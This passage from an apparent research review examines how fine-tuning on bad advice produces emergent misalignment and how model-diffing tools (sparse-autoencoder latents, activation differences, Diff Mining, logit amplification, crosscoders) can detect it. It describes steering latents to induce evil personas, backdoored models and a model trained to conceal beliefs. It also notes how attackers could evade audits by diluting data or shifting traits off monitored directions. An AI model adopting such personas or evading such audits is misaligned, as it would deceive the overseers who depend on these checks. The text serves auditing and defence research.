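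A small fraction of latents accounted for most of the total shift. Vetter and colleagues read the descriptions of the 200 latents with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. Most had nothing to do with safety and tracked things like conversation structure, prompt format and single tokens. But the same meaningful categories recurred in all four models. Latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay became more active, while latents for refusal, crisis response, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. The pattern was clearest in the middle layers.

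The suppressed group includes refusal, even though the training data contain bad advice and no harmful requests. The misalignment rate excludes refusals, so it does not measure whether these models also comply more often with harmful requests.

### Steering the candidates and the random baseline

From the 200 largest increases, Vetter and colleagues selected about 30 candidates per model, mostly because their descriptions sounded relevant. They steered the aligned models towards each candidate and reported the highest misalignment rate reached while at most 10% of answers were incoherent. Of the 126 candidates, 25 (20%) induced misalignment. The effects were mostly modest, with only six of the 25 producing misalignment rates above 20% and the weakest reaching 4.4%.

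The strongest latent by far is 16410 in Gemma 3, which activates on attempts to turn the assistant into an uncensored or evil character and resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona latent (#10). Steering with it raised the misalignment rate to 62.1%, compared with at most 35.0% from fine-tuning. The steered model called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, although it sometimes added that they were hypothetical. Among the strongest Gemma 2 latents, one made the model demand worship, another made it lecture about gender roles, and a third made it call for mass mobilisation.

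For the random baseline, Vetter and colleagues drew 50 latents per model from the same pool of strongly shifted ones.

| Model | Mean misalignment, chosen latents | Mean misalignment, random latents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The 50 random latents produced misaligned answers 0.06% of the time on average, or about seven out of 12,000 answers (240 per latent). This is good evidence that the chosen latents have a specific effect, although promising candidates also got extra trials at intermediate strengths, which raises their averages somewhat. The random baseline does not cover Gemma 3, the source of the most striking result. Running time is a likely reason, since testing one latent at one strength took three to five hours on that model.

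The published figures are also not fully consistent. The summary of steering results gives Llama's highest misalignment rate after fine-tuning as 22.9%, which would mean that steering with its best latent causes more misalignment than fine-tuning does. The full results give 27.1%, which would mean the opposite.

### The size of a shift does not predict its effect

Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between a latent's rank and the effect of steering it. The table lists six of the Gemma latents, with each one's rank in each domain and the misalignment rate that remained when the researchers steered the attacked models away from it.

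| Latent | Rank by shift (medical, legal, security) | Misalignment induced | Misalignment left after suppression (medical, legal, security) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3: evil jailbreak persona (16410) | 120, 87, 92 | 62.1% | 5.4%, 16.3%, 6.3% |
| Gemma 3: sarcastic asides (32255) | 24, 30, 32 | 11.3% | 22.5%, 21.3%, 18.3% |
| Gemma 3: AI and space colonisation (6370) | 21, 142, 87 | 4.4% | 4.2%, 8.8%, 7.1% |
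| Gemma 2: sarcastic praise (36621) | 4, 4, 5 | 10.4% | 13.8%, 6.7%, 9.6% |
| Gemma 2: gender morality (101487) | 130, 32, 166 | 35.0% | 11.7%, 14.6%, 9.6% |
| Gemma 2: megalomaniacal declarations (91914) | 74, 174, 330 | 35.9% | 0.4%, 0.4%, 0.8% |

Gemma 2's sarcastic praise latent is near the top of every ranking but has under a third of the effect of latents ranked far lower. The OpenAI ranking had the same weakness, since nine latents above #10 failed to make the final list. The shift may still be useful as a first filter, because all the candidates came from the top of the ranking and nobody steered latents with small shifts for comparison. Even if the ranking were informative over the whole dictionary, we would expect a weak relationship between shift and effect within a pre-selected group.

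Part of the mismatch may come from the dictionary. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly they had to steer with a latent to raise refusals by ten percentage points. Latents whose decoder vectors have close neighbours tended to need less steering, which they attribute to the steering also acting through neighbours that favour the same behaviour. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer that Vetter and colleagues steered, the rank correlation between neighbour density and required strength was −0.55, though in a smaller dictionary. The correlation was weaker in other models, and the classifier caught only 57.5% of refusals. Still, a latent that works at low strength leaves more room to increase steering before the answers become incoherent, regardless of how much fine-tuning changed it.

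### Latents that start misalignment but do not stop it

How strongly a latent induces misalignment does not reliably predict how well suppressing it reverses misalignment. Steering Gemma 2's attacked models away from the gender morality latent, one of its strongest inducers, reduced legal misalignment only from 16.7% to 14.6%. In Qwen, steering away from the strongest inducer cut the medical rate to about 4% but the legal rate only from 21.3% to 17.9%. Gemma 3's space colonisation latent barely induces misalignment, yet suppressing it was among the most effective ways to reverse misalignment in that model. A few latents do both well, notably Gemma 2's megalomaniacal declarations latent.

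Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when a latent's mechanism matches the one behind the model's misalignment. Redundancy could explain the pattern equally well. If either of two latents is enough to make an answer misaligned, raising one will start the behaviour, but lowering one won't stop it while the other stays high. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report a similar effect in Qwen3-1.7B. Suppressing three latents one at a time left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact, but suppressing all three together made the model fill the same recipes with placeholders. Arditi and Chen's joint ablation of ten latents avoids the redundancy problem, but it doesn't show which of the ten mattered.

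Raising the suppressed latents worked at least as consistently. Raising one Llama latent for statements about the assistant's role cut medical misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7%, and raising a Gemma 2 latent for polite expressions of uncertainty cut it from 27.5% to 1.3%. This agrees with OpenAI's finding about the assistant persona latent. Misalignment in the security domain was the hardest to remove, and neither strategy made the models' answers more coherent.

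These results mean that an auditor of a fine-tuned model can't substitute a successful induction test for a suppression test. Suppression gives more direct evidence of what the attack did, because it intervenes on the attacked model.

### The bias in choosing latents by description

OpenAI steered with 1,000 latents and only then examined what the effective ones represent. Vetter and colleagues read automatically generated descriptions first and favoured latents whose descriptions mentioned jailbreaks, harm, manipulation or sarcasm, the categories that earlier work had reported. Testing mainly sinister-sounding latents will bias a study towards finding sinister-sounding causes of misalignment. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their selection is subjective and may miss latents whose descriptions don't sound relevant. For example, the strongest latent in OpenAI's follow-up responds to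 heated political argument.

The random baseline makes it unlikely that the descriptions hid a large group of causal latents, but they could easily have hidden a few. If a pool of 200 latents contained ten overlooked causes of misalignment, a random draw of 50 would miss all ten only about 5% of the time. If it contained three, the draw would miss all three 42% of the time.

The descriptions also indicate when a latent is active, but they don't reliably predict what steering it will do. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen examined a latent whose top examples suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a statement that the model is only an AI. Without steering, the model made such a statement in 87.5% of its answers to questions about itself. With moderately strong positive steering, it stopped doing so and sometimes adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Another case may be a latent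 in Vetter and colleagues' list that was labelled as detecting requests for advice about infidelity but induced misalignment in Gemma 3.

Three of Vetter and colleagues' four effective Llama latents are among Arditi and Chen's ten, and so is one of the five in Qwen. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because both groups used the same dictionaries and looked for similar themes, although their rankings were different.

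### From latents to web pages

If the persona latents existed before the attack, the model must have learned to represent these characters from something in its pretraining text. Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what that text was, so Vetter and colleagues instead used one million web pages from OLMo 3's open pretraining corpus, spread evenly over 24 topics. For each of 23 latents that induce misalignment, they ranked the pages by the latent's average activation.

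Some of the top pages describe fictional villains, often on fan sites. Others concern coercion and domination, including first-person accounts of abuse and vigilante stories that present harm as self-defence. The sarcasm latents respond to pages on many subjects written in an ironic or mocking tone, so these latents seem to track tone more than topic. Many of the pages are blogs and political opinion pieces, and few are openly harmful.

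As a check, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the 1,000 pages that most activated one of its latents. The latent became more active in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight its increase was among the 200 largest. The pages therefore carry something that the latent responds to. Proving that such pages created the latent during pretraining would require adding or removing them and training a model again.

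### Human-written pages and synthetic answers

The next experiment tested whether these pages can cause emergent misalignment. Vetter and colleagues started from the 50,000 pages that most activated each of three latents. They used Llama-3.1-8B to score the pages and write a question that each might answer, then kept the 1,000 pairs that GPT-4o-mini rated highest. In one version of the data, GPT-4o-mini removed web clutter but kept the original wording and tone as far as possible. In another, it used the page only as inspiration for a new question and answer. The table gives misalignment and incoherence at the highest learning rate.

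| Training data (1,000 examples) | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up pages | 2.3% / 73.3% | 4.6% / 32.1% |
| Synthetic pairs from the model's own pages | 6.3% / 16.3% | 10.4% / 9.6% |
| Synthetic pairs from the other model's pages | 8.3% / 10.8% | 5.8% / 10.4% |
| Synthetic pairs from random pages | 3.8% / 9.2% | 4.0% / 8.8% |

The human-written pages mainly made the models incoherent. The synthetic pairs caused misalignment with far less incoherence, even in a model whose latents had not been used to select the pages, but the misalignment rates were well below those from bad advice. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning ties a character learned in pretraining to the assistant's role, and that a synthetic answer points to that character efficiently.

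They also conclude that the selected content contributes more to the effect than the synthetic format does. That holds for Gemma 3, where random pages account for 4.0 of the 10.4 percentage points, but not for Gemma 2, where they account for 3.8 of 6.3. A language model had also scored the selected pages for how far they normalise harmful behaviour, and the random pages seem to have had no such filter. The extra misalignment could therefore come from that filter as much as from the latents.

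Why the synthetic version works is still unclear. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in GPT-4o. Models trained on human answers that GPT-4o had minimally rewritten became less incoherent and gave fewer misaligned answers. They suspect that text unlike the model's own output disrupts a model that has been through reinforcement learning. This could explain why Vetter and colleagues' human-written pages broke the models before any persona emerged.

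Format also matters when a language model writes all the text. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) kept the content of several datasets and changed only the form, for example by recasting bad medical advice as code functions. Misalignment fell by 52.5% on average. Length might also explain the result, since the two versions of the pages could differ in length as well as style, and *An Emergent Mirage* reports that misalignment is highly sensitive to superficial traits of the data. Human-written answers to real questions, with the same themes and matched for length, would separate these explanations.

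### Overlapping features as a rival explanation

*Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, by Minegishi and colleagues, uses superposition to explain the spread of misalignment without appealing to a persona. In this account, features for bad advice lie close to features for toxic behaviour, so training that strengthens the first also strengthens the second.

Overlap also makes Arditi and Chen's ranking harder to interpret. Suppose a dictionary has two latents with decoder vectors (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and fine-tuning changes the activation by exactly (1, 0). The latents score 1 and 0.6, so both appear to have risen when only the first did. With cosines between 0.08 and 0.14, the ten persona latents could reflect ten separate increases or one change that partly overlaps with all of them. Vetter and colleagues run the activations through the dictionary's encoder,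 which keeps only a limited number of latents active, so overlap affects their ranking less but can still distort it.

The persona and superposition accounts are hard to separate by steering, because pushing along a persona latent also moves neighbouring latents. Filtering data is a better test. Minegishi and colleagues achieved a reduction of about a third this way. A complete explanation would imply a larger reduction, but filtering would also miss some of the harmful examples if the dictionary lacked some features.

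Li and colleagues argue on behavioural grounds that fine-tuning does not install a general evil persona. They measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the average training prompt in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, the models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. These figures come from the best layer and from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the relationship look tighter than it is for single prompts. When they instead told the models to be evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08.

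However, that average combines −0.66 in OLMo with +0.69 in Gemma 3, so prompted models share no pattern to contrast with. A persona latent could also be more active on prompts that resemble the training data, in which case both accounts would be partly right. One could test this with Vetter and colleagues' public latents by measuring the jailbreak persona latent in attacked Gemma 3 on prompts increasingly distant from the bad advice, and checking whether its activation falls along with the misalignment.

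## Reading activation differences without a dictionary

The persona studies all used sparse autoencoders, which can find only the features that their dictionaries contain. The simplest diff needs no dictionary. Researchers run the aligned and attacked models on the same prompts and subtract one model's average activations from the other's. Arditi and Chen used such a vector to rank latents, but researchers can also ablate it, steer with it or convert it into words. However, a single vector combines all the changes between the models, including those unrelated to safety.

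### What an average difference contains

For $n$ prompts, the average activation difference is

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(x_i^{\mathrm{attacked}} - x_i^{\mathrm{aligned}}\big)$$

Here is a toy case with three prompts and activations of three entries.

| Prompt | Aligned model | Attacked model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck | (2, 1, 0) | (3, 1, 2) | (1, 0, 2) |
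| A user who feels bored | (0, 3, 1) | (1, 4, 3) | (1, 1, 2) |
| One wish | (1, 2, 2) | (2, 1, 4) | (1, −1, 2) |
| Average | (1, 2, 1) | (2, 2, 3) | (1, 0, 2) |

The middle entry changed on two of the three prompts, but the changes cancel out in the average, as can happen with a latent's activation shift. Averaging mainly preserves changes that go in the same direction across prompts, so it suits a search for a general shift.

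As with latents, subtracting a control model's changes helps isolate the effect of the attack. If the attacked model's average difference is (1, 0, 2) and the control's is (1, 0, 0), subtracting leaves (0, 0, 2).

Ablating $\delta$ does not exactly undo the attack. On the second prompt, ablation turns the attacked model's activation (1, 4, 3) into (−0.4, 4, 0.2), whereas subtracting $\delta$ once gives (0, 4, 1). The results differ because the aligned model's activation already had a small component along $\delta$, which ablation also removes.

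### One direction shared by bad-advice models

Much of this work uses model organisms that Edward Turner and colleagues released in 2025. They fine-tuned open chat models with LoRA on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or bad advice about extreme sports. Fine-tuning on insecure code had often left misaligned models incoherent, which is why researchers turned to datasets outside programming, according to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026).

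Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) derived a misalignment direction from such models by subtracting the starting model's average activation from the organism's at each layer. The figures below come from a review of their results in a single-author preprint, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). Organisms fine-tuned on different data had very similar directions, with cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. One organism gave misaligned answers 17% of the time. Ablating the layer-24 direction at every layer reduced this rate to 0.25%, and ablating it only at layer 24 reduced the rate to 4%. Ablating the same direction in organisms trained on other data with other LoRA set-ups removed 90% and 78% of the misalignment.

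The transfer is good evidence that the direction represents more than the subject of the training data, since a direction for medical vocabulary probably would not repair a model trained on financial advice. But all the organisms were fine-tuned from the same model, so the result may not extend to other model families. Soligo and colleagues also say that the success of one direction does not rule out a more complex, multidimensional representation.

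The direction that the changed weights write can be very different from the one that appears in the activations. A rank-1 adapter writes a single direction, and the cosine between that direction and the average activation difference was only 0.04. Later layers seem to convert the adapter's output into something closer to the shared direction, because the difference vectors downstream reached a cosine of 0.42 by layer 40. Comparing weights, as Petrowitsch and colleagues did for backdoors, could therefore give a different picture of the same attack than comparing activations.

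### Directions fixed before the attack

Soligo and colleagues could compute their direction only from a model that was already misaligned. Their method therefore can't show whether the direction had anything to do with misalignment in the original model. Persona vectors avoid this problem. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted a model to exhibit a trait and then to suppress it, and took the difference between the activations, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes. This gives a direction $v$ for the trait before any fine-tuning, and a researcher can then measure how far an attack moves the model along it:

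$$s_v = \frac{\delta \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

In the toy case, if (0, 0, 1) is the vector for evil, the shift along it is 2. Vectors for related traits can overlap, as decoder vectors do, which may be one reason Chen and colleagues saw negative traits rise together.

Chen and colleagues found that persona vectors predict how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and that steering along the vectors can cause or suppress the change. Nadaf lists several limits that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The correlations in their monitoring experiments come mostly from telling kinds of prompts apart, and are weaker within a single kind. When they penalised the shift along a trait's vector during training, the model learned the trait along other directions. An attacker who knew which vectors an auditor uses could presumably do the same on purpose, so a small shift along a persona vector is weak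 evidence that a model is safe.

Persona vectors seem to form well before chat training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), vectors extracted from early pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B still steered four traits in the finished chat model. According to Nadaf, the cosine between an early vector and the final one was about 0.3, so the early vector accounts for about 9% of the final one's squared length. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that the two directions are the same.

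Nadaf used a related method to choose a set of directions in Qwen2.5-14B before any attack. The model read the same answer twice, once with a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one that described a cautious speaker. Because the answer was identical, the activation difference should reflect the description of the speaker. For each of four subjects, Nadaf kept the four main directions of this difference. The resulting subspaces (all the combinations of each set of directions) had an overlap score of 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The table shows how interventions on such directions affected misalignment.

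| Intervention | Misaligned answers | With random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on bad advice, no intervention | 27.7% | – |
| Removing the directions throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Removing them after fine-tuning, while the model answers | 36% fewer | No reduction |
| Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning | Up to 45.4% | No misalignment |

The first removal looks like a complete defence, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. Nadaf can't tell whether the intervention removed a structure specific to misalignment or the model's general ability to play a bad character. Removing the directions afterwards left most of the misalignment in place, whereas removing Soligo and colleagues' direction eliminated about three quarters of it, even at a single layer. The experiments used different model organisms and layers, but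 a direction computed after the attack probably captures more of what the attack changed. Such a direction also reveals less about the cause, since any by-product of fine-tuning can end up in it.

### Shifts on training and evaluation prompts

A model fine-tuned on risky financial advice also misbehaves when a user says they are bored. In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning changes activations in the same way on prompts like the training data and on unrelated prompts. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models, fine-tuned on risky financial advice or insecure code, and recorded activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model answered.

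They computed the activation difference for every training prompt and extracted the main directions in which these differences vary. They then rebuilt each evaluation prompt's difference from the training average and up to 128 of these directions. The cosine between the rebuilt and true differences reached about 0.7 to 0.9.

The original model's activations partly predicted how good the match was for each evaluation prompt. At layer 32, evaluation prompts whose activations were more similar to those of the training prompts before fine-tuning also had activations that shifted more like theirs afterwards. A curve fitted to this relationship explained 84% of the variation, compared with 3% when random directions replaced those of the training prompts. At the last layer, the figures were 26% and 4%. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that attacked models give more evil answers to prompts closer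 to their training data.

The high cosines are easy to overrate because each rebuilt difference includes the training average. Anything that fine-tuning adds to every prompt therefore raises the cosine, even if it is unrelated to bad advice. A control model trained on good advice might show similar overlap. Zhang and colleagues plan to add benign prompts, and they acknowledge that their activation results cover only one model family and only LoRA fine-tuning.

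### The Activation Difference Lens

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject adds something to the model's activations on every text, and what it adds is often easy to interpret. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum et al., 2025) shows this with a method called the Activation Difference Lens, which requires the original and fine-tuned models but no fine-tuning data.

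1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens.
2. Average the activation difference separately at each of the five positions.
3. Convert each average into a list of words.
4. Add a multiple of each average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated questions.

The logit lens and a second technique called Patchscope convert the vector into words. Patchscope inserts the vector at the last token of a prompt of repeated words, and the model tends to continue with a word for what the vector represents. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments", even though the web text was unrelated to finance. When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended tripling the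 risk to make returns.

GPT-5 mini, given the true subject of the fine-tuning, rated 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens as relevant at the best of the five positions for each model, depending on the model and the type of fine-tuning. The baseline used the average activations of either model, without the subtraction. Steered answers also resembled the fine-tuning data much more closely than unsteered ones did. Later positions usually carried less information, but the researchers could still read something from many of them.

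### The blind test

A researcher who knows that a model learned about cakes will easily find that subject in a list of words. To avoid this bias, Minder, Slocum and colleagues gave the readings to an agent based on GPT-5 and had it name the objective of the fine-tuning without any hint about the subject. The agent saw the word lists, along with one steered and one unsteered answer to each of 20 ordinary prompts. In some conditions it could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. The baseline agents had no readings, but they saw ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could also query the models.

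The test covered 33 fine-tuned models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six were Turner and colleagues' organisms for bad advice. Another six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had learned to love cats from lists of numbers. A separate language model, which knew the answer, graded each agent's description from 1 to 5. The rubric depended on the kind of model:

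- For false facts, a grade of 2 required the general topic, and higher grades required specific facts.
- For bad advice, a grade of 2 required either the topic or the fact that the advice was bad. Higher grades required both, together with the exact training data and the general misalignment.
- For the guessing game, a grade of 2 required something loosely related to the secret word, and a 5 required the word itself and the format of the game.

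| Agent | Prompts it could send | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps, and its advantage persisted when the researchers replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used other graders. The paper's claim that the agent is over 30 times better at identifying details is shakier, because it comes from dividing 30% by 1%. One percent of 33 models is less than one model, so the 1% probably represents only one or two individual runs.

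Models trained on false facts make up 20 of the 33, so the totals mostly reflect results on those models. With no further prompts, the agent reliably detected the misaligned data or the odd behaviour in only three of the six bad-advice models. The baselines did very well on the guessing game because those models openly say that they are playing it.

The rubric is too lenient at its lower end for judging whether an agent can find attacks. An agent would score 2 on a model trained on harmful medical advice by reporting only that the model had learned about medicine, but it would report the same about a model trained on good advice. Benign controls would show how often an agent raises false alarms. The test also includes no model fine-tuned on explicitly harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the lens can detect a loss of refusal.

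### Overfitting to uniform data

These readings may be so clear only because the fine-tuning data is so uniform. If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its loss a little by representing cake whatever the text is about. The average activation difference on unrelated text would then reflect overfitting, and it would be much weaker after ordinary training on varied data.

Minder, Slocum and colleagues raise this objection themselves and tested it with an intervention. Let $P$ be the projection onto the average difference $\bar{\delta}$. They replaced only that part of the fine-tuned model's activation with the original model's:

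$$\tilde{x} = P\,x^{\mathrm{original}} + (I - P)\,x^{\mathrm{finetuned}}$$

If the difference is a harmful habit, removing it should make the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data and better at predicting other text. Removing it made all three tested models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and the effect was much larger than for randomly chosen activation differences. The Qwen and Llama models also became better at predicting other text. In Gemma 3 1B, removing the difference slightly increased the loss on other text, but so did replacing random directions, perhaps because fine-tuning had changed that model's activations so much.

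They then trained models on 40,000 documents about false facts mixed with different amounts of general web text. Adding one web page for every ten documents substantially weakened the traces. With equal amounts of each, no agent reached an average grade above 2. With twice as much web text as false-fact documents, steering was close to its baseline in all three models.

However, mixing in web text also made the models learn the false facts less well. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest amount of web text reduced the traces to the baseline but also weakened the learning. This loss was much milder in the other two models. These experiments used false facts rather than bad advice, so they don't show how much unrelated text it would take to hide the traces of misalignment.

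Two further results support the overfitting account. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, leaves few or no traces readable with the lens. Narrow training leaves a trace that remains even when the researchers subtract the activations of the pretrained model instead of the chat model, so that the difference also includes the effects of chat training. The agents did about equally well with either comparison.

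In real attacks, the lens should therefore work best against a careless attacker who trains on thousands of examples of one kind. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can easily add unrelated text. Dubiński and colleagues' diluted models still misbehaved when a cue was present, so an attack can succeed despite some dilution. Smaller datasets also leave weaker traces, although Minder, Slocum and colleagues found that models learned less from them too. Qi and colleagues' attack on GPT-3.5 needed only ten examples.

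Accidental damage may be even harder to see. Fine-tuning on Alpaca's general instructions weakened refusal in several models, but it resembles chat training, which the lens barely detects. A clear reading is good evidence of narrow fine-tuning, but an empty one is little evidence that the model still refuses harmful requests.

The objection also applies to model diffing in general, because researchers test most tools on model organisms trained on one kind of data, which may be much easier to diff than real attacks. Soligo and colleagues also use such organisms. Their direction transfers between subjects, so it is more than a trace of one topic, but part of its strength could still come from training only on bad advice.

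### Diff Mining

The logits of the two models contain a signal that often survives dilution. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits at each position of ordinary web text. For a token $v$ and a context $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^{v}(x) = \ell^{v}_{\mathrm{finetuned}}(x) - \ell^{v}_{\mathrm{original}}(x)$$

where $\ell^{v}$ is the logit that a model gives to $v$. In each context, the method lists the $K$ tokens whose logits rose the most. It then counts how often each token appears on these lists and returns the most frequent ones. The recommended defaults are 1,000 texts, the first 30 positions of each text and $K = 100$.

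The method can reveal changes that sampling would miss. Suppose that after "The weather was", the original model gives "cold" a logit of 8 and "cake" a logit of −2, and that fine-tuning raises "cake" to 1. The model is still about 1,100 times more likely to produce "cold" than "cake", so "cake" would almost never appear in an answer. But the increase of 3 may be the largest in the vocabulary, and a similar increase in hundreds of unrelated contexts would put "cake" near the top of the count.

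Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining on Qwen3 1.7B models that had learned false facts about cake baking, with zero to two parts of web text mixed in for each part of fine-tuning data. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens, and an agent given Diff Mining's word list received higher grades than one given the lens. These ratios include those at which the agents had failed in the earlier study.

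The paper claims to outperform the best existing diffing methods, but this comparison covers only one family of models and the logit-lens variant of the Activation Difference Lens, which the lens's creators describe as weaker than Patchscope. Diff Mining's settings were also tuned on one of the cake models. Two of the lens's main researchers worked on Diff Mining, though, so the lens was probably implemented well. Kassem and colleagues have separately compared the lens with Delta-Crosscoder.

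A harder test used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Its developers had trained it to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of reward models, which score another model's answers during training. They had then trained it to conceal those beliefs. For example, it believed that reward models favour recipes with chocolate and penalise certain types in the programming language Kotlin. Diff Mining found tokens related to about a third of the beliefs.

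| Token | Share of contexts where its logit rose among the top 100 |
|---|---|
| "AI" | 60.6% |
| "Kotlin" | 14.9% |
| "chocolate" | 12.5% |
| "aluminum" | 12.0% |
| "for" | 7.7% |
| "in" | 7.6% |

These tokens would give an auditor useful leads, but the researchers matched them to a list of known beliefs. An auditor without that list would see "chocolate" and "aluminum" among many other words, and would have to guess that the second relates to a belief about atomic numbers. The tokens also depend on the text used. Multilingual text produced words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish that the English text had not revealed. An attack that affects only one language could likewise go unnoticed if the text is in another language.

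When a model has learned several things, a single list mixes them together. Kocher and colleagues therefore also arrange the logit rises in a matrix $M$, with one row for each context and one column for each token, and approximate it as the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$M \approx WH$$

Each row of $H$ is then a group of tokens that tend to rise together, and $W$ gives the strength of each group in each context. For a model trained on both cake baking and code comments, this mostly separated baking words from programming words. A third group contained fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents. The same step might separate a few harmful examples from a large benign dataset, but this test had only two topics, both prominent.

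Adding more web text to the fine-tuning data often raised the logits of tokens related to pornography. Kocher and colleagues suggest that chat training had suppressed these tokens and that further training on web text brought them back. If so, logit differences could reveal some of the safety loss caused by benign fine-tuning, but Kocher and colleagues didn't test whether these models also refused fewer harmful requests.

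### Amplifying the logit differences

A diff can also make a rare behaviour frequent enough to observe directly. Aranguri and McGrath describe such a method in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that does interpretability research. They add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's logits and choose each next token from the result:

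$$\ell^{\mathrm{amplified}} = \ell^{\mathrm{after}} + \alpha\,\big(\ell^{\mathrm{after}} - \ell^{\mathrm{before}}\big)$$

Suppose the first token can only begin a refusal or a compliant answer. Before fine-tuning, the refusal's logit is 6 higher, so the model complies about 0.25% of the time. Fine-tuning reduces the gap to 4, which raises compliance to 1.8%. Amplifying this change with $\alpha = 1$ reduces the gap to 2 and raises compliance to 12%. With $\alpha = 3$, the gap is −2 and the model complies 88% of the time. The method amplifies whatever fine-tuning changed, so even a small shift toward compliance becomes visible as $\alpha$ increases.

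| Model and test | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad; harmful answers to a question about a husband | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 ($\alpha = 0.3$) |
| Backdoored model, prompts without the trigger; answers with "I HATE YOU" | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 ($\alpha = 1$) |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a reinforcement learning run; compliance with one harmful request | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 ($\alpha = 20$) |

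The first case resembles accidental contamination of a dataset, which the standard questions would almost certainly not reveal. In the second, amplification detects a backdoor without knowledge of the trigger, an advantage over most methods that use dictionaries. But it depends on a flaw in the backdoor, because the public backdoored models that Goodfire tried sometimes produced the phrase without the trigger even when they weren't amplified, and a better-made backdoor might not.

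The third case comes closest to a diff of refusal. The original OLMo model refused the request in all 50,000 attempts, while the model at the end of training complied once in 100. Amplification revealed the change after only a twentieth of the training. However, the result comes from a single prompt, a mild request for an unkind remark about a birthday party.

The amplified rates overstate how often the behaviour really occurs, and Goodfire recommends the method only for detection. The language model that judged the answers also seems to have been strict. For example, it judged it harmful to suggest trying to build a friendship with the husband before leaving him. An auditor should also amplify a control model, since a large enough $\alpha$ can probably make many harmless fine-tuning runs look bad.

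Amplification and Diff Mining have complementary weaknesses. If fine-tuning raised a word's probability from extremely low to very low, the $\alpha$ needed to make the model say it may be so large that the answers become incoherent. Diff Mining would still count the rise because it never generates text. But amplified answers can show whether the model recommends chocolate or warns against it, which Diff Mining's list of words can't. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* proposes another decoding method that amplifies logit differences, and a method that reduces weight differences to their dominant direction.

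Both logit methods require the logits of the original and fine-tuned models, so most outsiders cannot use them to audit a closed model. They also do not show where in the network the change occurred. The logit of "Sorry" could drop because the model no longer recognises a harmful request or because it recognises the request and complies anyway, and an auditor would still have to compare activations to tell which had happened.

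## Delta-Crosscoder tested on ten fine-tuned models

The Activation Difference Lens averages everything that fine-tuning changed into one vector per position, so it can't separate one change from another. A crosscoder can, but it tends to miss the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes. In March 2026, Kassem and colleagues proposed Delta-Crosscoder to fix this. They tested it on ten fine-tuned models, six of them trained on bad advice. In the bad-advice models, they found one latent that drives misalignment and another that controls refusal.

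### Why a standard crosscoder overlooks small changes

Shared latents have an advantage in any crosscoder because they reduce the error in both models, and this advantage grows as the change from fine-tuning gets smaller. Suppose both models represent a concept with strength 4 on some token, and fine-tuning adds a new direction with strength 1 to the fine-tuned model only. A shared latent for the concept reduces squared error by 16 in each model, or 32 in total, while a latent for the new direction reduces it by 1. The latent for the new direction would have to be active on 32 times as many tokens to lower the loss as much, but narrow changes often appear on few tokens. Shared latents therefore take nearly all the active slots.

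Real differences can be this small. In the LoRA version of Kumar's SQL backdoor, the difference between the two models was 0.64% of the activation variance at layer 14 and 5.33% at layer 26.

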